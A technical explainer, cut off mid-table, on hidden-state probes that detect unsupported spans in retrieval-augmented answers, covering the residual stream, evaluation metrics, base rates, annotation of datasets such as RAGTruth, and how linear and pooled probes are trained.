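# Hidden-state probes for detecting unsupported text in retrieval-augmented answers

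## Unsupported text, hidden states and probes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched by a search system, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Customer-support chatbots and tutoring systems use RAG. The model can still add material that the documents don't contain. One way to detect these additions is with a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes an answer to estimate whether the documents support the text.

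Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages, used a retriever to pick the five or ten most relevant to a question, and gave those passages to a second model, which wrote the answer.

### Support and truth

Suppose the search returns this passage: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. Workers completed it in 1889." A user asks when workers finished the tower, and the model answers: "In 1889, in time for the World's Fair." The date comes from the passage. The remark about the World's Fair is true, but it is an unsupported span because the passage neither states nor implies it.

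| Answer | Relation to the passage | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "In 1889" | supported | yes |
| "In 1889, in time for the World's Fair" | adds something | yes |
| "In 1889, in time for the Olympic Games" | adds something | no |
| "In 1899" | contradicts it | no |

A true answer can contradict its documents if the documents are wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, but the model answers 1998, the correct year.

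The first RAG system sometimes gave correct answers without support. On a set of open questions, Lewis and colleagues found that it answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) creates such cases deliberately by giving each prompt two hidden completions that the model cannot tell apart, one of which makes a given guess right and the other wrong. Of 64 cases that called for evidence, 21 ended in an unsupported answer. Ten of these answers were wrong and eleven were right, so a check on accuracy alone would have passed eleven guesses. The near-even split follows from the design and does not estimate how often guesses are right in practice.

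Guesses were wrong much more often in news summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked three annotators to judge each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported text, and over 90% of the added material was false. When nearly all unsupported text is also false, researchers studying probes will have difficulty distinguishing a classifier that detects falsehood from one that detects lack of support.

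Maynez and colleagues also made two distinctions that later work kept. They counted paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document as supported, so "in the nineteenth century" would be supported in the Eiffel Tower answer. They also separated intrinsic errors, which distort the document's own material, from extrinsic errors, which bring in material from elsewhere. They were willing to accept true additions that improved the summary. RAG applications are usually stricter, and Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count true additions as unsupported in *RAGTruth*, a corpus of nearly 18,000 annotated answers.

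The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) uses "intrinsic" for text that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for text the source neither supports nor contradicts. In its example passage, a man named Deckard can now afford a Nubian goat for his wife, Iran. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" contradicts the passage, while a remark that the Nubian is a British breed adds to it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines intrinsic errors as anything inconsistent with or unsupported by the input, and extrinsic errors as departures from the training data. The remark about the breed is therefore extrinsic under the 2023 definition and intrinsic under the 2025 one. "Contradicting error" and "added error" are plainer names for the two 2023 categories.

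The difference matters for detection because a contradicting error conflicts with something in the documents, while an added error has no counterpart there. In the answers that CH-Wang and colleagues collected, added errors were 1.8 times as common as contradicting ones. In edited news summaries, their probes detected added errors more easily than contradicting ones at every layer of the model.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

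A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. For token $i$ after layer $\ell$ it is

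$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{e}_i + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{(k)} + \mathbf{m}_i^{(k)}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the token's starting vector, $\mathbf{a}_i^{(k)}$ is what attention adds at layer $k$, and $\mathbf{m}_i^{(k)}$ is what the feed-forward network adds. The vector $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of that token at that layer. (Some researchers also read the two additions separately.)

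In the lowest layer, the vector for "Fair" in the Eiffel Tower answer identifies little more than the token. In higher layers, attention can have added information from "1889", the question and the passage. The hidden state can therefore carry information about how the phrase relates to the passage, and a probe is meant to extract that information. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so an answer of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

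Researchers don't have to save these hidden states while the model is writing. A model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one, appending it and repeating. Only the draw is random. The hidden state at a given token depends only on the prompt and the answer up to and including that token. A researcher who has kept the prompt and the answer can therefore recover the original hidden states by feeding both back through the model in a single pass, using the stored tokens instead of drawing new ones. This is called forced decoding.

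The prompt, tokenization, model weights and numerical precision all have to match. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) accidentally used different precisions in training and in use, and their probes' AUROC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Forced decoding also works on text from another model, so the observer, whose hidden states the probe reads, need not be the generator, which wrote the answer.

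### Where probing came from

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, here "supported" or "unsupported", from a language model's hidden states. Training the probe does not change the language model.

The idea began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to each of many layers of a trained network and measured how well each probe identified the object in a picture. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

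A later layer cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself, but it can put that information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion printed beside a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits held more information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph. In RAG, the hidden states of a stored answer are likewise a fixed function of the input text, so they hold no evidence about support beyond what the passage, question and answer already contain. A probe can succeed only because the model has put some of that evidence into a form the probe can use.

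Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the method to true and false statements. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34 in place of 1, and recorded a language model's hidden states as it processed each one. They trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to classify the sentences from these states, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing so that it could not succeed by learning the facts of one subject. Half of the sentences were true, and average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Prompting one of the models to judge the sentences, with a few solved examples, was barely more accurate than chance.

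No passage accompanied those sentences, and Azaria and Mitchell said explicitly that they were studying truth without respect to any particular input. A perfect support probe would flag the World's Fair remark, but a perfect truth probe would not.

CH-Wang and colleagues made support the target of their probes. They had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, continue conversations from a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked the smallest spans that would need to change to make each text consistent with its source, and the probes learned to predict these marks. Ridder and Schilling (2024) studied question answering in *The HalluRAG Dataset*. They drew the questions from Wikipedia material newer than the models' training data, so that the models would be unlikely to answer from their parameters. Their classifiers labelled sentences with up to 75%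 accuracy. By October 2026, probes by Rathmayr and colleagues had reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on whole answers from RAGTruth.

### Scores and base rates

Accuracy, F1 and AUROC measure different things, and some of them change with the data even when the detector stays the same. A probe gives each item, whether a token or a whole answer, a score, and its user flags every item that scores above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported items that are flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are high.

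A detector's precision and F1 depend on how many of the tokens are unsupported. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unsupported tokens and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are unsupported, a base rate of 5%, it makes 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, for a precision of 30% (40 out of 135) and an F1 of 0.43. If half of the 1,000 tokens are unsupported, the same detector makes 400 correct flags and 50 false alarms, for a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84. Accuracy is not a useful measure at the 5% base rate, because this detector labels 89.5% of the tokens correctly, while one that never flagged anything would label 95% correctly.

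Real probes show the same effect. The best single probe of Rathmayr and colleagues has an F1 of 0.763 on a test set in which 34.9% of answers contain unsupported text. F1 drops to about 0.40 on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the two generators with the lowest rates of unsupported text, near 10%. A deployed detector will probably face low base rates too, since better generators make fewer such errors. High base rates raise F1. CH-Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 on conversations and 0.75 on news summaries, but 70% of the conversational replies contained an error. Random flagging at the best rate scored 0.79 on the conversations and 0.43 on the summaries, so the improvement over chance was larger on the summaries.

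AUROC removes the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right],$$

where $t$ is the score of a randomly drawn unsupported item and $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of supported items that score above it. The base rate appears nowhere in the formula, which is why AUROC is convenient for comparing datasets, and also why a good AUROC can coexist with a flood of false alarms.

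Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each unsupported item in a ranking, counting from the top. In the rankings U S S U S S and S U U S S S, which list six tokens from highest score to lowest, U is an unsupported token and S a supported one. Both rankings put six of the eight pairs of unsupported and supported tokens in the right order, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. Average precision is 0.75 for the first and 0.58 for the second, which has a false alarm in top place. Guessing gives an average precision of about the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point this out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* for the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. An average precision of 0.40 is therefore eight times chance when 5% of tokens are unsupported, and worse than chance when half are.

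Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-based measures when one class is rare, but McDermott and colleagues dispute this as a general rule. They prove that average precision gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positives are common over improvements in groups where they are rare. The extra weight at the top is an advantage for someone who will read only the most suspicious spans. AUROC is the more consistent measure for comparing probes across datasets, provided that each dataset is reasonably uniform.

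A probe can score well by recognising what kind of answer it is given, even if it cannot tell whether the documents support that answer. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of two kinds of answer, one unsupported 10% of the time and the other 60%. A classifier that recognised only the kind, and gave every answer of the second kind the same higher score, would reach an AUROC of 0.77 (counting ties as half) without any information about whether a particular answer matched its documents. Rathmayr and colleagues report a milder case: their best probe scores 0.894 on pooled answers from six generators, but averages 0.857 when they test each generator separately. They add that when the training and test sets are annotated under the same conventions, the test set alone cannot show that a probe tracks support rather than those conventions. CH-Wang and colleagues, whose probes did poorly on tasks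 outside their training data, left open the possibility that no consistent signal of unsupported text exists.

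## How unsupported spans are labelled

A probe learns to reproduce its labels, so bad labels limit what it can detect. Most labels begin as marks that a person or a language model makes on a finished answer. Software turns the marks into one label per token, and researchers often reduce these to one label per sentence or per answer, losing information at each step.

### From marks to labels

Suppose a passage dates the Eiffel Tower's completion to 1889, and a model answers: "In 1899, in time for the World's Fair." Under the smallest-span rule of CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators would mark "1899" and "in time for the World's Fair". These marks are character positions, but a probe needs labels for tokens. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so "1899" becomes four tokens, and only the third differs from the passage. A simple rule labels every token that overlaps a mark, so all four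 digits count as unsupported. But the hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that point, and at "1" and "8" the model has not yet written anything wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern that the signal of an error might appear before the marked span, if the model is already heading towards the error, or only after it.

Merging several annotators' marks loses more information. CH-Wang and colleagues label a token unsupported if at least two of three annotators marked it. If one annotator marks only "in time for", another marks only "World's Fair" and the third marks nothing, no token is marked twice, so the error is left out of the labels even though two annotators noticed it.

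Researchers usually label a whole answer as unsupported if it contains at least one unsupported span. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this with RAGTruth's question-answering data and acknowledges that it discards the type and severity of each error. An answer with one wrong word gets the same label as one that is invented throughout. The rule also compounds annotators' mistakes. An annotator who marks 2% of supported sentences as unsupported will mislabel about 18% of fully supported ten-sentence answers.

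*HalluRAG* labels only whole sentences, so *CORTEX* (2026) copies each sentence's label to all of its tokens. If only the year in "Workers completed the tower in 1899" is unsupported, every word is still labelled unsupported. A probe trained on these labels can learn which sentences contain errors, but the labels don't mark where in the sentence the errors are.

### Spans marked by people

According to *CORTEX*, RAGTruth is the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to test detectors token by token. Niu and colleagues built the corpus by giving 2,965 inputs to six generators from 2023 (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) and collecting 17,790 answers. The inputs are 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 943 news articles to summarise, and 1,033 businesses to describe from Yelp data and customer reviews. The share of answers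 with unsupported text differs widely between these tasks. Researchers train on 15,090 of the answers and test on the other 2,700, as in *LUMINA* (2025).

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They saw the source and all six answers on one page and marked each unsupported span. They classed each span as a conflict or an addition, and as evident or subtle. Saying that a restaurant takes reservations when the data show that it doesn't is an evident conflict. Writing "cooked onions" when the recipe has only "onions" is a subtle addition. In total, they marked 14,289 spans in 7,664 answers.

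Two annotators labelled each answer independently. They agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third review followed when their marks differed considerably. Some of this agreement is luck, which the statistic kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Unsupported text appears in 43.1% of the answers. Two annotators who each flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time, so 91.8% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83.

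Both annotators could have missed the same spans despite their high agreement, and it seems they often did. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers, released as RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. In their own recheck of 2,675 answers from the test split, a language model picked out the 1,546 answers where its label differed from the original, and two of the researchers reviewed those. They found 1.68 times more unsupported cases than the original annotators had. Part of the tenfold rise in RAGTruth++ could come from a stricter standard, or from splitting long spans into short ones.

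When annotators miss unsupported spans in training data, detectors can learn to miss similar ones. Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on RAGTruth, against the new RAGTruth++ labels. When it flagged an answer, it was correct 92% of the time, but it flagged only 23% of the answers that contained unsupported text. Missing labels also distort tests, because when a probe catches a span the annotators missed, the detection counts as a false alarm.

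Agreement was lower in the dataset of CH-Wang and colleagues, which has 4,684 news summaries, 924 conversational replies and 4,998 restaurant descriptions. The errors are natural, but the researchers partly controlled how often they occur by choosing the number of worked examples in each prompt to balance supported and unsupported text. After a pilot round with seventeen annotators, the researchers revised the guidelines, and three annotators then marked every answer. Kappa for whole answers was 0.39 on the summaries, 0.50 on the conversations and 0.55 on the restaurant descriptions.

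CH-Wang and colleagues also had another professional annotator study the training labels, practise with feedback, and then judge the test answers. Against the majority labels, this annotator scored an F1 of 0.55 on news summaries, and the best probe scored 0.75. The probe had learned from more than 3,000 labelled summaries what this panel tended to mark, so its higher score does not show that it judges support better than a careful reader.

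Less careful annotators can also mark too much. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short highlights written from longer descriptions. Experts who checked a sample found that slightly over half of the marked spans contained no error. The suspected cause was that workers marked information as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the long source.

### Labels written by language models

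Ridder and Schilling automated nearly the whole process for *HalluRAG*. GPT-4o read a recent sentence from Wikipedia, wrote a question about it and quoted the answer. Each question went into two prompts, one with the relevant passage and one with unrelated text. Llama 2 and Mistral models answered both. GPT-4o then judged whether each sentence of their answers conflicted with the passage, was grounded, contained factual information and failed to give a clear answer. A fixed table converted these four judgements into a label for each sentence, and the final dataset had 19,731 usable sentences.

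*HalluRAG* labels "I don't know" as an error if the passage contains the answer and as correct if it doesn't. The refusal contains no unsupported claim in either case, so an error label can mean either unsupported text or a failure to answer.

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) extended the approach to tokens with a dataset called RAGognize, which they used to train a detector also called RAGognizer. Four Llama and Mistral models each answered 2,315 prompts that contained the necessary evidence and 2,308 that didn't, producing 18,492 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with its passages and marked the unsupported parts.

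Both datasets use only facts newer than the generators' training data. HalluRAG's facts date from after 22 February 2024, and RAGognize's from after 23 May 2024. Researchers usually can't check what a model learned in training, but it can only have found these newer facts in the passage. If it gives a specific answer without the passage, that answer must be a guess.

This restriction removes many of the cases where a model adds something true from memory, which are the cases that distinguish a support probe from a truth probe. It also works only for models that predate the facts. Ridder and colleagues ran many of the answers through Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model that may have seen some of these facts in training.

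The automatic labels have high reported accuracy, but they were checked on small samples. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 96.05% against 274 human-labelled sentences from *HalluRAG*. Gemini reached 95.4% on 100 RAGognize answers labelled by one person. The Gemini check covered only whether an answer contained unsupported text, not which tokens Gemini marked, although the token labels are the main reason to use the dataset.

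Labelling is harder with long documents. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset whose sources average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. A commercial language model labelled the dataset's answers with 74.9% accuracy. Trained annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two agreed, so the researchers collected up to six votes per sentence. *HalluRAG*'s prompts contain at most five chunks of 750 characters, and GPT-4o was given the relevant passage and the quoted answer when it labelled. Its accuracy on that task is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it would label answers based on long documents.

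Language models also make different labelling mistakes from RAGTruth's human annotators. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to label answers that three newer models generated from RAGTruth prompts. A manual check found that the labelling model's mistakes were mostly flagging too much, and that clear misses were rare. Training a probe on both sets of labels would therefore combine human labels that miss many errors with machine labels that wrongly flag some text.

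Using a language model's labels for testing can be worse than using them for training. Chen and colleagues tested a detector made by prompting a language model with a few examples. Its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a language model but only 0.692 against human labels, presumably because the two models made similar mistakes. Training a fine-tuned detector on the machine labels lowered its F1 on human-labelled tests only from 0.663 to 0.643. These detectors read text, not hidden states, but the results suggest that a limited budget for human labels should go to a probe's test set first.

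### Constructed errors

Annotators have to read many supported answers to find each natural error, especially when the generator is good. Researchers can instead create errors on purpose.

One way to get labelled examples is to instruct a language model to write wrong answers, as was done with GPT-3.5-turbo for *HaluEval*, a widely used benchmark. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a detector and got an F1 of 0.996 on *HaluEval*, against 0.671 on natural errors in RAGTruth's question answering. *HaluEval* has a higher proportion of wrong answers, which raises F1, but recall was also lower on RAGTruth, at 0.700 against 0.993. The detector saw only text, so the wrong answers in *HaluEval* must be recognisable without hidden states. Some labels may also be incorrect, because the model may fail to write a wrong answer when told to, and the supposedly correct answers may contain natural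 errors.

Another way to label unsupported spans is to edit a correct text. CH-Wang and colleagues used *BUMP*, a set of human-written news summaries that people had edited to contradict the article or add information to it. The edits change, for example, who did something, what they did, or when and where it happened.

For conversations and restaurants, the researchers altered the source and left the answer unchanged. One reply describes Elvis as one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The source originally described him as one of the century's most significant cultural icons, and the researchers changed this to one of its least well-known musicians. For restaurants, they removed attributes or replaced them with random ones. If the attribute "pub" is removed from the data, a description of the place as a pub becomes unsupported. The researchers checked the altered sources by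 hand and fixed those that hadn't produced an error.

They then trained and tested probes on every combination of natural and constructed errors. The table gives F1 for whole answers. The last column shows the score that random flagging at the best rate gets on natural errors.

| Task | Train natural, test natural | Train constructed, test natural | Train natural, test constructed | Train constructed, test constructed | Random, test natural |
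|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (edited answers) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Conversations (altered sources) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants (altered sources) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on constructed errors did worse on natural errors in all three tasks. On restaurants the probe did no better than random flagging, and on conversations it did only slightly better. It kept more of its advantage on news summaries, even though the constructed training set there was smaller than the natural one. The constructed restaurant errors may have been too easy. The procedure changed about half of a restaurant's attributes on average, so a probe could succeed by detecting gross mismatches without learning to spot one wrong detail.

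In the reverse direction, probes trained on natural errors had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94 on the two sets with altered sources, where flagging everything would score 0.67. Only the sources differ in these sets, so this is decent evidence that the probes respond to the relation between answer and source. But on the edited summaries, the probe trained on natural errors scored only 0.17. Half of those summaries contain errors, so if at least half of the probe's flags were correct, it caught only about a tenth of the summaries with errors.

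CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that differences between their annotation instructions and *BUMP*'s may be responsible. Human authorship can't be the whole explanation, since people also wrote the answers in the altered-source sets. The threshold may matter too. Only 28% of the natural news summaries contained errors, against 70% of the conversations and 54% of the restaurant descriptions, and a probe trained on fewer errors tends to give lower scores. Such a probe could rank the edited summaries fairly well and still score nearly all of them below the threshold. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, but CH-Wang and colleagues report only F1.

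### Disputed cases

Annotators need conventions for cases that the definition of support doesn't settle, such as additions that are true but missing from the source. Niu and colleagues count additions as unsupported but tag those that may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data don't mention payment. The tag covers 13.5% of all spans in RAGTruth and 29% of those in question answering. Researchers can use it to test whether a probe flags additions that are probably true, although the tag is based on an annotator's judgement, not a fact check.

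Some fields in the Yelp data are empty, and generators often treat an empty field as "no". RAGTruth counts this as an error and tags it separately. The tag covers 11.5% of all marked spans, but 59% of GPT-4's marked spans in the business descriptions. Not counting these spans as errors would remove most of GPT-4's marked errors on that task.

Inferences are harder to separate from errors. Maynez and colleagues accepted anything a reader can infer from the document, while CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to mark conclusions that the source doesn't state explicitly. For example, they count "high prices" as unsupported if the data give a price range of more than £30, and "adults only" if the data say a restaurant is not family-friendly. But they accept "child-friendly" as a paraphrase of "family-friendly". A probe trained on their labels may flag inferences that Maynez and colleagues would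 accept.

Annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. For a restaurant described as "high rated", one annotator marked both words and another marked only "high". CH-Wang and colleagues therefore give partial credit when they score spans. Recall is the average share of each marked span that the detector covers, and precision is the average share of each detected span that annotators marked. If the final label covers only "high" and a probe flags "high rated", recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

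The convention for labelling opinions can make some token labels impossible for a probe to learn. In one example from the guidelines, the source gives "turkey" as the name for three consecutive strikes in bowling. Annotators ignore the opinion "yea it is pretty hard" if the reply goes on to use the source, but mark it as unsupported if it is the whole reply. These words have the same hidden states in both replies because the text up to and including them is identical, so a probe that reads only those hidden states cannot label the words correctly in both.

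## How a classifier turns hidden states into scores

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. For the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ of one token,

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the token is unsupported. The total $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive or negative logits give probabilities near 1 or 0. Statisticians call this model logistic regression.

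Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let $\mathbf{h} = (0.5, -1, 2)$, $\mathbf{w} = (1.2, 0.4, 0.9)$ and $b = -1$. The logit is

$$1.2 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 1.0,$$

and the probability is 0.73. The cross-entropy loss measures how far this is from the label $y$, which is 1 for an unsupported token and 0 for a supported one:

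$$L = -\left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the token is unsupported and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if it is supported. Confident mistakes increase the loss much more. For example, a probability of 0.99 on a supported token gives a loss of 4.6.

Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to reduce the total loss over all labelled tokens. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{w}$ is $(p-y)\mathbf{h}$, so gradient descent adds a multiple of the token's hidden state to the weights if the token scores too low and subtracts one if it scores too high. If the example token is unsupported, one step with step size 0.1 changes the weights to (1.21, 0.37, 0.95) and the bias to −0.97, which raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.76.

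### Pooling tokens and combining layers

A linear probe on a single token depends on the language model's own attention to have brought in the relevant information from earlier tokens. CH-Wang and colleagues also tried an attention-pooling probe, which combines the hidden states of all the answer's tokens so far. The probe learns a second vector, $\mathbf{q}$, and uses it to decide how much each token should count:

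$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_{i,j}\,\mathbf{h}_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{i}\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h}_k)}, \qquad p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i).$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens so far, and their products with $\mathbf{q}$ are 0, 0 and 1.1. The exponentials are 1, 1 and 3, so the tokens get weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If their products with $\mathbf{w}$ are −1, 0 and 3, the pooled logit is $-0.2 + 0 + 1.8 = 1.6$, and the probability is 0.83. Classifying the weighted average of the hidden states gives the same logit as averaging the tokens' own logits with the same weights.

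Another variant combines layers. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe for the attention part and the feed-forward part of every layer, or 80 probes for the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B. They then froze these probes and trained a further logistic regression on the 80 probabilities. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used a simpler ensemble, averaging the probabilities from the five layers that did best in cross-validation. On their data this raised the AUROC only from 0.952 for the best single layer to 0.954, but it removes the need to pick one layer.

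### Weighting rare errors

When only 5% of tokens are unsupported, a probe that gives every token a probability of 0.05 has an average loss of 0.20, although it detects nothing. Researchers often counter this by giving the rare class more weight in the loss. "Balanced" weights give both classes equal total weight, so at a 5% base rate each unsupported token gets a weight of 10 and each supported token a weight of 0.53. Rathmayr and colleagues use balanced weights, but they classify whole answers, and about 45% of RAGTruth's training answers contain unsupported text, so their weights are close to 1.

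Balanced weights also shift the predicted probabilities, so a token with a true 5% chance of being unsupported would score about 0.5. This affects how many tokens pass a fixed threshold more than their ranking, so F1 can change a lot while AUROC barely changes.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations. A language model labelled these entities as true or false by searching the web, so the probes target truth rather than support from supplied documents. The researchers give tokens inside any labelled entity, true or false, ten times the weight of other tokens.

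Their loss has a second part, which compares each entity's label with the highest score among its tokens. This helps when a label covers more than the error. In the earlier example, all four digits of "1899" have the label "unsupported", although only the third differs from the passage. If the digits score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, the ordinary loss is 5.2, mostly from the first two digits, while the loss on the highest score is 0.11. For a supported entity, the same rule pushes every token's score down, because any high score raises the maximum. Obeso and colleagues start training with the ordinary loss and gradually shift to the maximum.

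Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, use focal loss, which reduces the influence of tokens that the probe already classifies well. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p_t)^\gamma$, where $p_t$ is the probability assigned to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, a common choice, the loss on a supported token that scores 0.05 falls from 0.05 to about 0.0001, while the loss on an unsupported token with the same score falls only from 3.0 to 2.7. Removing the focal term lowered the AUROC by 0.37, but because this term was also the main loss on individual tokens, the drop doesn't show how ordinary cross-entropy would have performed in its place.

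### From token scores to an answer score

One way to score an answer is to take its highest token score. This matches the usual labelling rule, under which a single unsupported span makes the whole answer unsupported. Obeso and colleagues use the highest token score for entities and for whole solutions to mathematics problems.

Longer answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm under this rule. If 1% of supported tokens score above the threshold and their scores are independent, the rule will flag 18% of fully supported 20-token answers and 63% of fully supported 100-token answers. Scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real increase would be smaller. Smoothing the scores can also remove isolated spikes.

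Rathmayr and colleagues instead average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, then apply one linear probe to the result. They also standardise the average and project it onto 512 directions, but these steps are linear too, so the probe as a whole still computes a single weighted sum.

Averaging can dilute short errors. If an error raises the logits of four tokens by 5 points each, the average rises by 1 point in a 20-token answer but by only 0.2 points in a 100-token answer. Mean pooling therefore works best when an error also affects the hidden states of later tokens, or when unsupported answers differ from supported ones throughout. Attention pooling can reduce this dilution by giving suspicious tokens more weight. For their answer-level probes, CH-Wang and colleagues pooled over the whole answer and trained on one label per answer, without using the span marks.

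The two approaches can complement each other. LettuceDetect, the text classifier trained on RAGTruth, scores individual tokens, and Rathmayr and colleagues used the highest token score as the score for the whole answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.894 for their best mean-pooled probe. A weighted average of the two scores reached 0.924. They chose the weights on the test set, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC. Some of the gain may come from combining different models rather than different ways of pooling.

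### Partial credit for spans

Probes that score tokens can also show where an error is. CH-Wang and colleagues measure this with their partial-credit F1. If $A$ is the set of annotated spans and $P$ the set of predicted ones, recall and precision are

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A}\frac{|s\cap P^*|}{|s|}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s\in P}\frac{|s\cap A^*|}{|s|},$$

where $A^*$ and $P^*$ are all the tokens inside annotated and predicted spans.

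If annotators mark tokens 5 to 8 and the probe flags tokens 7 to 10, the spans share tokens 7 and 8. That is half of each span, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.5. A rule that required exact matches would give 0.

Short spans count as much as long ones. If the annotators also mark token 15 and the probe flags exactly that token, recall and precision both rise to $(0.5+1)/2 = 0.75$. Counting tokens individually would give a recall of 0.6, because the probe found three of the five marked tokens. If the probe misses token 15, recall falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.33.

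### The first support probes

CH-Wang and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 2 13B's natural errors in news summaries, conversations and restaurant descriptions. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% to choose settings such as the best layer, and 20% for testing. The test sets contained about 940 summaries, 185 conversational replies and 1,000 restaurant descriptions. The table gives F1 for whole answers and partial-credit F1 for spans.

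| Method | Answers: news | Answers: conversations | Answers: restaurants | Spans: news | Spans: conversations | Spans: restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned random flagging | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
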